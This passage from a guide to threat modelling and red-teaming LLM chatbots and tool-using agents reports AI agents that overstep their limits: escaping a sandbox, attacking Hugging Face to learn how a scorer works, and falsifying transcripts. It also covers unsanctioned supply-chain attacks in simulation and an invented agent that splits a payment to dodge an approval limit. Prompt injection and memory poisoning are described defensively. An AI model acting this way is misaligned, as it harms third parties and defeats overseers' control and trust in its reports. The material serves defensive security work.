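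This is weak evidence about threat modelling in general. It concerns one system, the developers had not applied the methods themselves, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which categories. They left a category empty when the match was unclear, so they may have undercounted matches. Scoring the methods against OWASP's list also favours lists, because a method got no credit for a threat outside the ten categories.

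Each method combines a diagram with its own catalogue of threats, so none is an example of pure derivation either. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the catalogues or drawing conventions included supply-chain elements such as outside AI libraries. Even a careful analyst will miss threats that the method's catalogue omits.

The diagrams probably account for other gaps. A data-flow diagram shows what moves between components while the system runs. It does not normally show who wrote a library (supply chain), what an account has permission to delete (excessive agency), or whether a report's reader will believe it (misinformation). The methods missed all three risks.

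The Japanese procedure prompts planners to consider most of them. Planners record the origin and version of each component, the privileges of each plug-in and how the model's output is used, and misinformation is one of the procedure's evaluation perspectives. It should therefore do better than the three methods, but nobody appears to have tested it in a comparable way, and planners who are asked the right question may still not write the scenario.

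### Before the workshop or after it

Participants who study a list before the workshop arrive with a shared vocabulary and know about attacks they would otherwise have missed. The disadvantage is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever idea came first. A group that begins with ten headings may write one scenario for each and stop. R-1 in the chatbot exercise may be an example, since it is close to a definition of prompt injection with some business damage added. But an experienced planner might have written the same sentence from memory, and there seems to be no direct study of whether lists anchor red teams.

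Checking a threat list after the discussion can reveal omissions without narrowing the discussion. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, security teams already use the OWASP list as a coverage checklist for threat modelling and red teaming. An entry reveals a gap if the team can't point to either a scenario that covers it or a fact about the system that makes a scenario unnecessary.

The table applies this check to the chatbot exercise, using the 2026 list. The matches are approximate.

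| OWASP entry | In the exercise | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | R-1 | Add instructions hidden in documents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | R-1, R-5, R-6 | Nothing |
| Excessive agency | No scenario; no other system receives the output | Check what the plug-in's account permits |
| Supply chain | No scenario | Write one, for example about the plug-in |
| Data and model poisoning | R-2, for documents only | Find out whether the company tuned the model, and on what |
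| Unbounded consumption | R-3 | Nothing |
| Misinformation | R-2 and R-4, both with bad input | Add a false answer to an ordinary question |
| Hidden context exposure | No scenario of its own | Check the system prompt for secrets |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | R-5, in part | Ask whose searches can reach which documents |
| Improper output handling | No scenario; people read the output | Ask whether anyone copies it into scripts |

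This takes perhaps an hour and produces several questions that the seven scenarios did not cover. Supply chain is the clearest gap, and one of the categories that all three methods in the July 2026 study missed.

However, a single mark against a broad entry is weak evidence that the team has covered it. R-1 would have been enough to tick off prompt injection, although it doesn't cover instructions in documents. For an entry this broad, the team can go through the nine impacts in the Japanese catalogue, or ask who could put an instruction in each source of text on its map.

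The check also shows what the lists miss. R-7, in which garbled input makes the answers unstable, has no obvious place in OWASP's list. R-6 discloses sensitive information, but its cause is an administrator's mistake, which a catalogue of attacks would not include. None of OWASP's entries or the catalogue's fifteen impacts is mainly about unfair treatment. A team that wrote scenarios only from these lists would probably never ask whether the chatbot blames foreign employees more readily than others. The matrix of evaluation perspectives can reveal that omission, so the team needs both the lists and the matrix.

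The best time to introduce a threat list depends on the group's expertise. If the group includes experienced attack planners, they already know the common attacks, so the others can wait to read the list until a first set of scenarios exists. A group without such expertise should probably read one beforehand, because missing prompt injection altogether is worse than giving it too much attention.

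## Attack trees and hazard analysis as other ways to find scenarios

In the Japanese workshop method, attack planners begin with a component, such as the knowledge database, and the group then works out what damage could follow. A team that begins instead with an asset, an attacker's goal or a loss it considers unacceptable will probably find some different scenarios.

Planners who start from the company chatbot's database think of planted documents and mistaken uploads. If they start from the loss "a customer's network goes down", they may think of an employee who asks the chatbot how to change the customer's firewall and follows an instruction from an outdated document. Nobody planted that document, and it was correct when someone uploaded it.

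### Events and assets in ISO/IEC 27005

ISO/IEC 27005 is an international standard for managing information security risks, now in its fourth edition (ISO, 2022). According to PECB, a company that certifies people in such standards, the previous edition described a single series of activities in which an organisation identified its assets, the threats to them, its existing controls, its vulnerabilities and the consequences. The 2022 edition describes two approaches that start at different levels. According to ANSI, the American standards body, it also introduced the concept of a risk scenario.

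- In the **event-based approach**, a team considers who or what could cause harm and how this would affect the people and organisations with an interest in the system. The result is a set of high-level "strategic scenarios".
- In the **asset-based approach**, a team starts from the things it has to protect and looks for threats and vulnerabilities. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand edition, places "operational scenarios" under this approach.

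A strategic scenario for the chatbot might be that a competitor recruits an employee to learn about customers' weaknesses. An operational scenario would describe how the employee's prompt retrieves an incident report without any check on whether the employee may read it. A red team needs both, because it tests the steps in the operational scenario and uses the strategic one to understand why an attacker would take them.

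A British standard, BS 7799-3, treats asset-based and event-based risk assessment as fundamentally the same. O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, a book chapter, quotes its reasoning that an event is a threat exploiting a vulnerability, and the consequence is what happens to the asset. A team with unlimited time might therefore reach the same scenarios from either starting point, but real teams stop early, so where they start affects which scenarios they find. The chapter adds that an asset-based assessment can be too detailed and slow for some organisations. An event-based assessment risks having too little detail, because the team may describe a dramatic event without checking whether the system allows it.

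### Building an attack-defence tree

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. To build one, a team:

1. writes the attacker's goal at the top, which is the root of the tree;
2. asks what the attacker would need in order to reach it, and writes each answer as a branch;
3. marks how the branches combine: with OR, any one is enough; with AND, the attacker needs all of them; with sequential AND (SAND), the attacker needs all of them in a fixed order;
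4. divides the branches further until each ends in a step that someone could check or test;
5. attaches each defence to the step it makes harder, which turns the diagram into an attack-defence tree.

Here is a small invented tree for the company chatbot:

- **Goal: learn about an unrepaired weakness in a customer's network**
  - **First, both of these (AND):**
    - The database contains an incident report about the customer. *Defence: check documents before upload.*
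    - The attacker can question the chatbot, by **either of these routes (OR):**
      - using their own employee account. *Defence: limit which documents each employee can search.*
      - intercepting a colleague's connection. *Defence: stronger encryption.*
  - **Then, either of these (OR):**
    - Ask for the report plainly.
    - Use prompt injection to get round a refusal. *Defence: filter hostile prompts.*

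This tree has four paths because the attacker has two ways to get in and two ways to ask. Keeping the report out of the database blocks all four. The filter blocks only the two that use prompt injection, so the team should try the plain question first. A worksheet with one row per scenario would show less clearly that several attacks depend on the same document.

### A healthcare assistant in three trees

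Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, applied the technique to a model of a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The assistant consists of a web application, a platform that holds health records, a language model, outside tools such as translators, and an orchestrator, which is software that plans tasks, calls the tools and connects the other parts.

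The researchers took their threats from earlier work, in which they had examined each element of the system's data-flow diagram and drawn on MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list. They sorted the threats into three families:

- conventional attacks, such as stealing a password or intercepting traffic;
- adversarial attacks on the model, such as poisoning its training data;
- conversational attacks, such as prompt injection.

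The trees combine attacks from these families into paths. For example, an attacker might compromise a translation service by conventional means, hide an instruction in its output and so change the advice a clinician receives. Separate lists of conventional and conversational attacks would each contain only part of this scenario.

Nagaraja and Bahsi scored the paths with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Each leaf, meaning a step at the end of a branch, gets an exploitability score:

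$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors describe how close the attacker must be (attack vector), how difficult the conditions are (attack complexity), what access the attacker must already have (privileges required) and whether a legitimate user must act (user interaction). Easier attacks get higher scores. For each leaf, the researchers found a similar published software flaw and used its ratings.

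An OR branch takes the highest score below it, because the attacker can choose the easiest option. AND and SAND branches take the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. The researchers add the impact only once, at the root, to avoid counting the same damage at every step.

| Attacker's goal | Branches that scored 7.5 out of 10 | Other branches |
|---|---|---|
| Interfere with medical procedures | Prompt injection; poor session management; orchestration errors; model tampering | Intercepting the web session (5.9) |
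| Leak health records | Compromised user sessions; compromised model sessions; extracting training data | None |
| Disrupt access to records | Orchestrator abuse; resource exhaustion; failure of outside tools; prompt injection; model tampering; access control abuse | Flooding the model with prompts (6.5) |

Thirteen of the fifteen branches have the same score, so the scores barely help a team decide what to test first. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their assumptions: most of the attacks work over a network, no defences are in place, and each goal has one kind of serious impact. They argue that the trees are still useful for showing where the weaknesses are, which seems right. For example, prompt injection and orchestration errors both score 7.5, but the prompt injection path depends largely on compromised user devices and weak controls on prompts, while the orchestration path depends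 on whether the orchestrator checks its tasks and stored context.

The chatbot tree can illustrate a less obvious problem with the scoring rules. In the study, a malicious user scores 2.84, interception 2.22 and prompt injection 3.89. The calculation can leave out the presence of the report, since it is a fact to check rather than a step to carry out.

Suppose first that the employee's own account is the only way in. The path takes the lower of 2.84 and 3.89. Adding 3.60 for a serious loss of confidentiality gives 6.44, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5.

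Adding interception as a second way in gives the attacker another option but lowers the risk score. The study's rules give the injection step the attack complexity shared by most of the ways in, and treat a tie as high complexity. With one easy way in and one hard one, the injection score drops from 3.89 to 2.22 and the total drops to 5.9. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but it can make attacks look harder than they are.

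The same rules affect the comparison of defences. For prompt injection, the researchers compared four sets:

| Defences | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Protect users' devices | 6.5 |
| Add controls on prompts only | 5.9 |
| Make every way in harder | 5.3 |
| Make every way in harder and have a person approve important actions | 5.3 |

Human approval is at the top of the study's four-level cost scale, but it does not change the score because the entry points already limit the path. The researchers still value it as a last safeguard. Logs and alerts don't affect the score either, since they help people respond to an attack rather than make it harder to carry out. A hospital that chose defences by score alone might drop all three.

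The study is a modelling exercise, and nobody tested the attack paths on a working assistant. The trees also start from attackers' goals, so they would not include cases where the model gives a wrong dose to a patient who asks an ordinary question.

### From losses to unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from losses and doesn't require an attacker. It comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), she recognised that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part.

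The analysis has four steps. The outdated firewall instruction can serve as an example, with invented details.

**1. Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here, the loss is that a customer's network goes down, and the hazard is that the chatbot can retrieve firewall instructions that no longer apply.

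**2. Draw the control structure.** A controller is a person, program or organisation that makes decisions and acts on something. Feedback is the information the controller receives about that thing's state. In the example, a document manager controls the database by adding and withdrawing documents. The chatbot passes the documents' contents to an employee, who controls the customer's firewall. Employees could give the document manager feedback by reporting wrong answers.

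**3. Identify unsafe control actions.** The analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table lists them for withdrawing an old instruction.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The manager leaves the old instruction in place after a new firewall version comes out |
| The controller takes it when it does harm | The manager withdraws the instruction while some customers still have the old version |
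| The timing or order is wrong | The manager withdraws it a month late |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The manager withdraws the main manual but not the copies |

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) divides a complete unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. The first row of the table has the first four, and the hazard from step 1 is the fifth.

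**4. Find the loss scenarios.** The analysts ask why the unsafe action might happen. For example, the purchasing department may know when new firewall versions come out but have no reason to tell the document manager. When an employee then asks about a firewall, the chatbot summarises the old instruction accurately, the employee follows it correctly, and the customer's network goes down.

Every component in this scenario worked properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same general point about AI systems, that a loss can follow even when everything in a control loop operates as it should. A message from the purchasing department would have helped here, but a better model or a stricter filter would not. The red team can test this scenario by asking about several firewall versions and checking whether each answer fits the version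 in the question.

### An AI system for diagnosis

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to an AI system that suggests a diagnosis and explains its reasoning to a clinician, who makes the final decision. The analysis covers only the interaction between the clinician and the system, not faults in the data or the algorithm.

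They began with four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment, unreliable diagnoses and a loss of the clinician's trust. From these they derived 5 hazards, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. The hazards all arise in ordinary use:

- The clinician accepts the system's diagnosis without checking it.
- The clinician distrusts the system and ignores a correct diagnosis.
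- The explanation is unclear or inconsistent.
- The clinician and the system fail to communicate.
- The clinician misunderstands what the output means.

In one loss scenario, the explanation is technically correct but does not fit the way the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it. A red team looking for hostile inputs would have no reason to test this, and a check of the model's accuracy would not reveal it. Reducing one of the first two hazards can also increase the other, because a warning that discourages clinicians from trusting the system too much could lead them to ignore it when it is right.

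Several techniques can indicate which parts of an image influenced a diagnosis. As a safeguard, the researchers then proposed that the interface warn the clinician when these techniques disagree. On 40 images of skin lesions, two such techniques had an average overlap of 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hagiwara and colleagues treat anything up to 0.4 as low agreement. In their illustrative case, the system confidently labels an unusual mole as melanoma, and the clinician looks again after seeing an agreement score of 0.363.

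If that score uses the same scale, it is almost three times the average, and a warning set at 0.4 would appear on most images. Clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains that STPA analysts are supposed to repeat the process after adding a control, so a second round could list "the system warns about nearly every image" as an unsafe control action. The researchers have not yet tested the interface with clinicians.

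### The cost and limits of STPA

The number of possibilities grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. If each action can be unsafe in four ways, there are 80 unsafe control actions, which could lead to 320 loss scenarios. The analysis can also take a long time. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes the work of a team of seven at one clinic, which began before the first treatments on a new machine and continued through its first year of use. A chatbot team could start with two or three control actions that people already worry about.

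Analysts can also reach different results from the same material. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) call this normal for qualitative methods and present their findings as one defensible application. They chose STPA and two related methods over fault trees and similar techniques, which trace accidents to failures of individual parts.

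One related method works from early descriptions of a system. Carlucci and colleagues used it on the published safety policies of leading AI developers and found a named authority that could expand the use of a model before an audit but none that could restrict it, though the companies may have one internally. An unassigned control is hard to find with an attack tree because there is no component to attack.

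STPA can include attackers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards include a report e-mailed with known errors, which could be an accident, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis, which is an attack. STPA also has a security version, STPA-Sec. But STPA's four ways an action can be unsafe don't explain how prompt injection works, so the team still needs someone who knows current attacks.

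### Working back from catastrophe

Companies that develop the most capable AI models often begin threat modelling with the worst outcomes they can imagine, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this approach. Developers can look for precedents such as NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. They also decide which attackers to consider, from novices to well-resourced groups, and what skills and tools each would need.

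Suppose the outcome is that ransomware shuts down every hospital in a region. A criminal gang would have to get into one hospital's network, spread the ransomware to the others and lock the records before anyone could respond. If the gang can buy access and the ransomware but cannot write a program to spread it, the developer should test whether its model would help with that step.

In this example the model is the attacker's tool, whereas the company chatbot was a possible target. The victims are patients who may never have used the model. A team would learn very little about such a scenario from a diagram of the developer's own system.

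Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes and uses threat modelling to develop threat scenarios for each. The threat scenarios describe how different actors might use a model to produce the outcome, according to the original text quoted by Wccftech. The early framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), dated 8 April, announced a significantly updated version of the framework under a new name. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* adds loss of control as a third area but still pairs catastrophic outcomes with threat scenarios. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported in October that Meta used the same three areas to assess its Muse Wonder models. Meta could not rule out that the models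 would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower.

Loss of control is harder to fit into the form of a misuse scenario, which needs a person who wants to cause harm. People could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending it. For that case, it seems better to start from the loss and ask which controls could fail, as in STPA.

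Working backwards also depends on listing the right outcomes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance. Anything outside those categories falls into Kaplan and Garrick's residual category.

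The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company may do more than its policy shows. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and their criteria build on a framework that one of them helped write. They published the assessment in December 2025, before Meta's revision, so it does not show whether the new policy is better.

### Choosing a starting point

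A team that has held the Japanese workshop doesn't need to repeat the whole exercise with every other method. It could draw a tree for the attack it fears most, to find steps that several scenarios share, and then apply STPA to one decision that employees make with the chatbot's help. The assessments below of how much work each method takes and what it misses are partly judgements, since none of these studies compares all the methods on one system.

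| Method | Starting point | Cost | Strengths | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese workshop method | A component or data flow | Moderate to high; thirteen people took part in the chatbot exercise | Ties each scenario to a place in the system and covers several kinds of safety | Harm that occurs when every component works; steps that scenarios share |
| Asset-based approach | Something worth protecting | High if there are many assets | Thorough on leaks, alteration and loss of information | Harmful answers that involve no protected information |
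| Event-based approach | A source of risk and its effects on people | Low at first | Quick, and managers can contribute without technical knowledge | Whether the system actually allows the event |
| Attack-defence tree | An attacker's goal | Moderate; one tree for each goal | Joins different kinds of attack and shows which defences block several paths | Accidents and ordinary errors |
| STPA | An unacceptable loss | High; 20 control actions can lead to 320 loss scenarios | Finds missing feedback, misplaced trust and other harm without an attacker | Attack techniques that the analysts don't know |
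| Outcome-first threat modelling | A catastrophe | High; often needs outside experts | Keeps rare but enormous harms on the list | Everyday harms, and catastrophes that nobody has listed |

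## Scenarios for AI agents that act through tools

The company chatbot only produced text, so an employee had to act on an answer before it could harm a customer. An AI agent can cause harm directly because it acts through tools such as an e-mail account or a database. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one, until it ends the task or someone stops it.

Suppose a small building firm has an agent that pays its suppliers. The details are invented:

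- The assistant reads the accounts mailbox, compares each invoice with the firm's orders and books the payment.
- It uses the bookkeeper's bank login, which can pay up to £10,000 at a time and change suppliers' bank details.
- Its instructions tell it to pay only invoices that match an order, and to ask the bookkeeper about any invoice over £2,000.
- It keeps notes about suppliers from one week to the next.
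- A second agent, which handles purchasing, tells it which goods have arrived.
- It works overnight, and the bookkeeper reads its summary in the morning.

A team using the Japanese guide's three usage patterns would find some of the danger, because the model's output goes to another program and strangers can write to one of the model's sources. The patterns would not lead the team to ask how long a stranger's text stays in the notes, or how many payments the assistant can make before anyone checks them.

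### What to add to the map

| What the agent has | Add to the map | A scenario this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every action each tool allows, and whether anyone can undo it | The bank's confirmation arrives late, the assistant tries again, and the firm pays twice |
| Delegated permissions | Whose account the agent uses, and what that account permits | The assistant changes a supplier's bank details, which nobody meant it to do |
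| Lasting memory | What the agent stores, who can influence it and who can correct it | A false note from one e-mail misdirects a payment weeks later |
| Other agents | Which agents send it text or share a service with it | The purchasing agent wrongly reports a delivery, and the firm pays for goods it never received |
| Long tasks without review | When a person checks the work, and who can stop it | The assistant misreads one order in the evening and repeats the error all night |

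For permissions, the map should show both the limit stated in the instructions and the limit the software enforces. The assistant's instructions set a payment limit of £2,000, but the bank enforces a limit of £10,000. The model may misread or ignore the lower limit because it is only text in a prompt, so the team can't rule out an unapproved payment of £9,000.

If an assistant has memory, an attack can take effect long after it is made. A tester who sends a hostile e-mail and sees no wrong payment that day may record the attack as failed, although the assistant has saved a false account number for the next invoice. The assistant's saved notes are also an information asset, and the firm needs to protect them from alteration more than from exposure.

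Agents can influence each other even when the system diagram has no arrow between them. If two agents can both read from and write to a shared folder, one can leave text there that changes what the other does.

### Why the agent belongs on the list of actors

The personas in the chatbot exercise were all people. Scenarios for an agent should also list the agent itself as an actor, because it may exceed its authority while pursuing the goal its owner assigned, even when no attacker is involved.

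An agent that finds one route blocked may try another, whereas repairing an ordinary faulty component usually ends the problem. The team therefore has to ask what else the agent could reach, as it would with a human intruder. This is a reason to list the agent as an actor, although a team could instead treat it as a component that sometimes fails, and STPA already allows for software that makes decisions. The people who set the agent's goal and permissions are still responsible for the damage when the agent is listed as an actor.

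The agent's persona should state the assigned goal, how the owner measures success, what the agent can access, and what the agent should do if it cannot succeed. The persona doesn't need a motive.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI describes the case in a technical report published that August. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit a specified software weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in these runs, from one another, but it let them install software through an internal package service.

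The agents used this service to exchange messages and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems three days later.

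Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to a search for ready-made solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, removing the solutions from the internet would not have protected Hugging Face, because believing that it held a clue about the scoring was enough reason for the agents to attack it.

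OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the attack did not improve the agents' scores, because the scorer did not make the check they feared. It quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but then returned to the goal. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

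Several of OpenAI's assumptions failed, and each suggests a question for other teams.

| Assumption | What happened | What another team should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | The package service could reach it, and the agents went through the service | What can each permitted service reach? |
| Agents on separate tasks cannot communicate | They left messages in the package service | What can two agents both read and write? |
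| Each task has an intended solution | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198 | What does the agent do when its goal is impossible? |
| More working time only improves the measurement | Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board | When should the task end? |
| Staff will recognise a warning | A team noticed the messages in May, and on-call staff let a suspicious run continue in June | Who hears about odd behaviour, and who can stop the agent? |

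OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. In its later tests, running the model with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the company whose models caused the breach. The outside investigation was also limited, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, although they describe those agents as often unreliable.

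The behaviour has also occurred outside OpenAI's models and test environment. Anthropic disclosed similar attacks by its Claude models that July, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident the same month. UK AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

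UK AISI then built a test for one kind of unrequested action, the supply-chain attack, in which someone puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues gave OpenAI's models difficult security exercises with specified targets and counted how often a model instead attacked open-source projects outside the scope.

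GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Help Net Security describes these as completed attacks, but the institute's paper also counts attempts that the project's simulated maintainer blocked.

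The test conditions matter for interpreting these figures:

- Everything was a simulation. Other AI models wrote the results of the agent's commands, and the agent could not reach any real system.
- The researchers switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, separate safeguards whose purpose is to block such activity. They think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of it.
- In each exercise, internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts to solve the exercise had failed.
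- A language model wrote the 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behaviour. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns.

The 29.2% figure is therefore not the chance that an ordinary agent built on GPT-6 Astra will attack somebody. It may also underestimate how often the model would attack in the test, because some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying to create a fake account. The researchers' main reservation is that the model sometimes noticed signs of a simulation and gave this as a reason to attack. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

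In an experiment on the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing, researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so clear wording is an easy defence but not a sufficient one.

GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, it received an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. A map that shows human approval as a defence should therefore also show what the agent receives when nobody is there to answer.

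Asking an agent what it would do can give misleading results, although it takes less work than running a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's July incident in simulation with seven models and added evidence that the target was a real person. Six models frequently continued the attack in situations where, asked separately, they answered that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers suspect that this was partly because it recognised the test.

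All this evidence comes from security exercises, in which the assigned task is to attack something. An office assistant has a different task and usually more safeguards. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* describes a proof of concept in which agents did routine work for a fictional company, such as researching documents and maintaining backups, and in some situations took offensive actions against the company's network. This suggests that the problem can arise in ordinary work, but a test in a fictional company can't show how often it does.

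Teams should also be cautious about excluding a scenario because a technical barrier looks too hard for the agent to overcome. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The models were told to attack, their safeguards were off, and no human defenders responded, so the result shows what they were able to do under those conditions rather than how likely they are to attempt an attack.

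### OWASP's list for agents and a layered model

OWASP's general list for LLM systems includes excessive agency, and in December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The table applies the agentic list to the payment assistant. The examples are invented, and the matches with the Japanese guide's usage patterns are approximate.

| OWASP entry | Example | Closest usage pattern |
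|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An e-mail replaces the assistant's task with the sender's | Sources the model reads |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The assistant pays the same invoice repeatedly | Use of the output |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker uses the assistant to act with the bookkeeper's authority | None |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A plug-in for reading invoices contains hostile code | None |
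| Unexpected code execution | A file attached to an invoice leads the assistant to run a program | Use of the output |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false account number enters the notes | The model itself, in part |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone poses as the purchasing agent | Sources the model reads, in part |
| Cascading failures | One wrong delivery record leads to many wrong payments | None |
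| Human-agent trust exploitation | The bookkeeper approves a confident but false summary | Use of the output, in part |
| Rogue agents | The assistant exceeds its authority | None |

The list mainly adds questions about authority, memory and relations between agents. The guide covers some of this in its questions about plug-ins. The entry for rogue agents puts the agent on the list of actors, but the building firm can't use it to work out which goal might lead its assistant to ignore the £2,000 limit.

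MAESTRO, a method by the security specialist Ken Huang, helps a team find where such a problem could begin. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. the foundation model;
2. data operations, including stored documents and memory;
3. the agent framework, which connects the model to its tools;
4. deployment and infrastructure;
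5. evaluation and observability, meaning tests, logs and monitoring;
6. security and compliance, which runs through all the other layers;
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with people, businesses and one another.

The team looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers. The Hugging Face incident crossed at least three layers. The package service was part of the infrastructure layer, the messages sent through it belonged to the layer where agents interact, and the scorer the agents were trying to understand was part of the evaluation layer.

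Under MAESTRO, logs are a possible area of concern. A team that relied on the usage patterns could easily treat logs as a neutral record, because those patterns follow information into and out of the model. In the July incident, the agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI, by contrast, maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately see. The published accounts do not resolve this difference. The building firm's bookkeeper should compare the assistant's morning summary with the bank statement, because the summary is not an independent check on the assistant.

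### Three scenarios for the payment assistant

The first scenario begins with an outsider:

> A criminal who has broken into a timber supplier's mailbox e-mails the firm new bank details and asks it to keep them on file. The assistant saves them in its notes. Three weeks later, a genuine invoice arrives, and the assistant pays it into the criminal's account. The firm loses £1,800 and still owes the supplier.

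The sender's address is genuine and the amount is below the approval limit, so neither check would stop the payment. The e-mail doesn't need hidden instructions, because a change of bank details is ordinary business, so a filter for hostile prompts might not flag it.

The next begins with a user's mistake:

> The bookkeeper forwards four invoices to the assistant and writes "please deal with these". She wants it to file them, because the site manager is disputing one for faulty roof tiles. The assistant pays all four. The tile supplier now has less reason to replace the tiles, and the homeowner waits longer for a sound roof.

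Every invoice matches an order, and the assistant's reading of the message is reasonable, but the money has already gone. If the company chatbot had misunderstood the message in the same way, it would probably have given an unhelpful answer, and the bookkeeper could have asked again.

In the last scenario, nobody attacks the system and the bookkeeper makes no mistake:

> The firm has told the assistant to make sure no supplier is paid late. An invoice for £3,400 is due tonight, and the bookkeeper is on leave. The assistant asks for her approval and receives her automatic holiday reply. It then books two payments of £1,700, each below the approval limit. The bookkeeper would have known that the goods arrived damaged. The firm loses the money, and the bank's records show the payments under the bookkeeper's name.

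The assistant follows the wording of its limit but defeats the limit's purpose. The bookkeeper is also a victim, because she may have to prove that she did not make the payments. This scenario plausibly extends the approval results for GPT-6 Astra, but it is not a documented case.

| | Outsider | User's mistake | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of concern | The assistant's notes | The bookkeeper's request | The approval step |
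| Prerequisite to check | Can an e-mail change the account number that the assistant uses? | Do the order records show disputes? | Does the bank enforce the £2,000 limit? |
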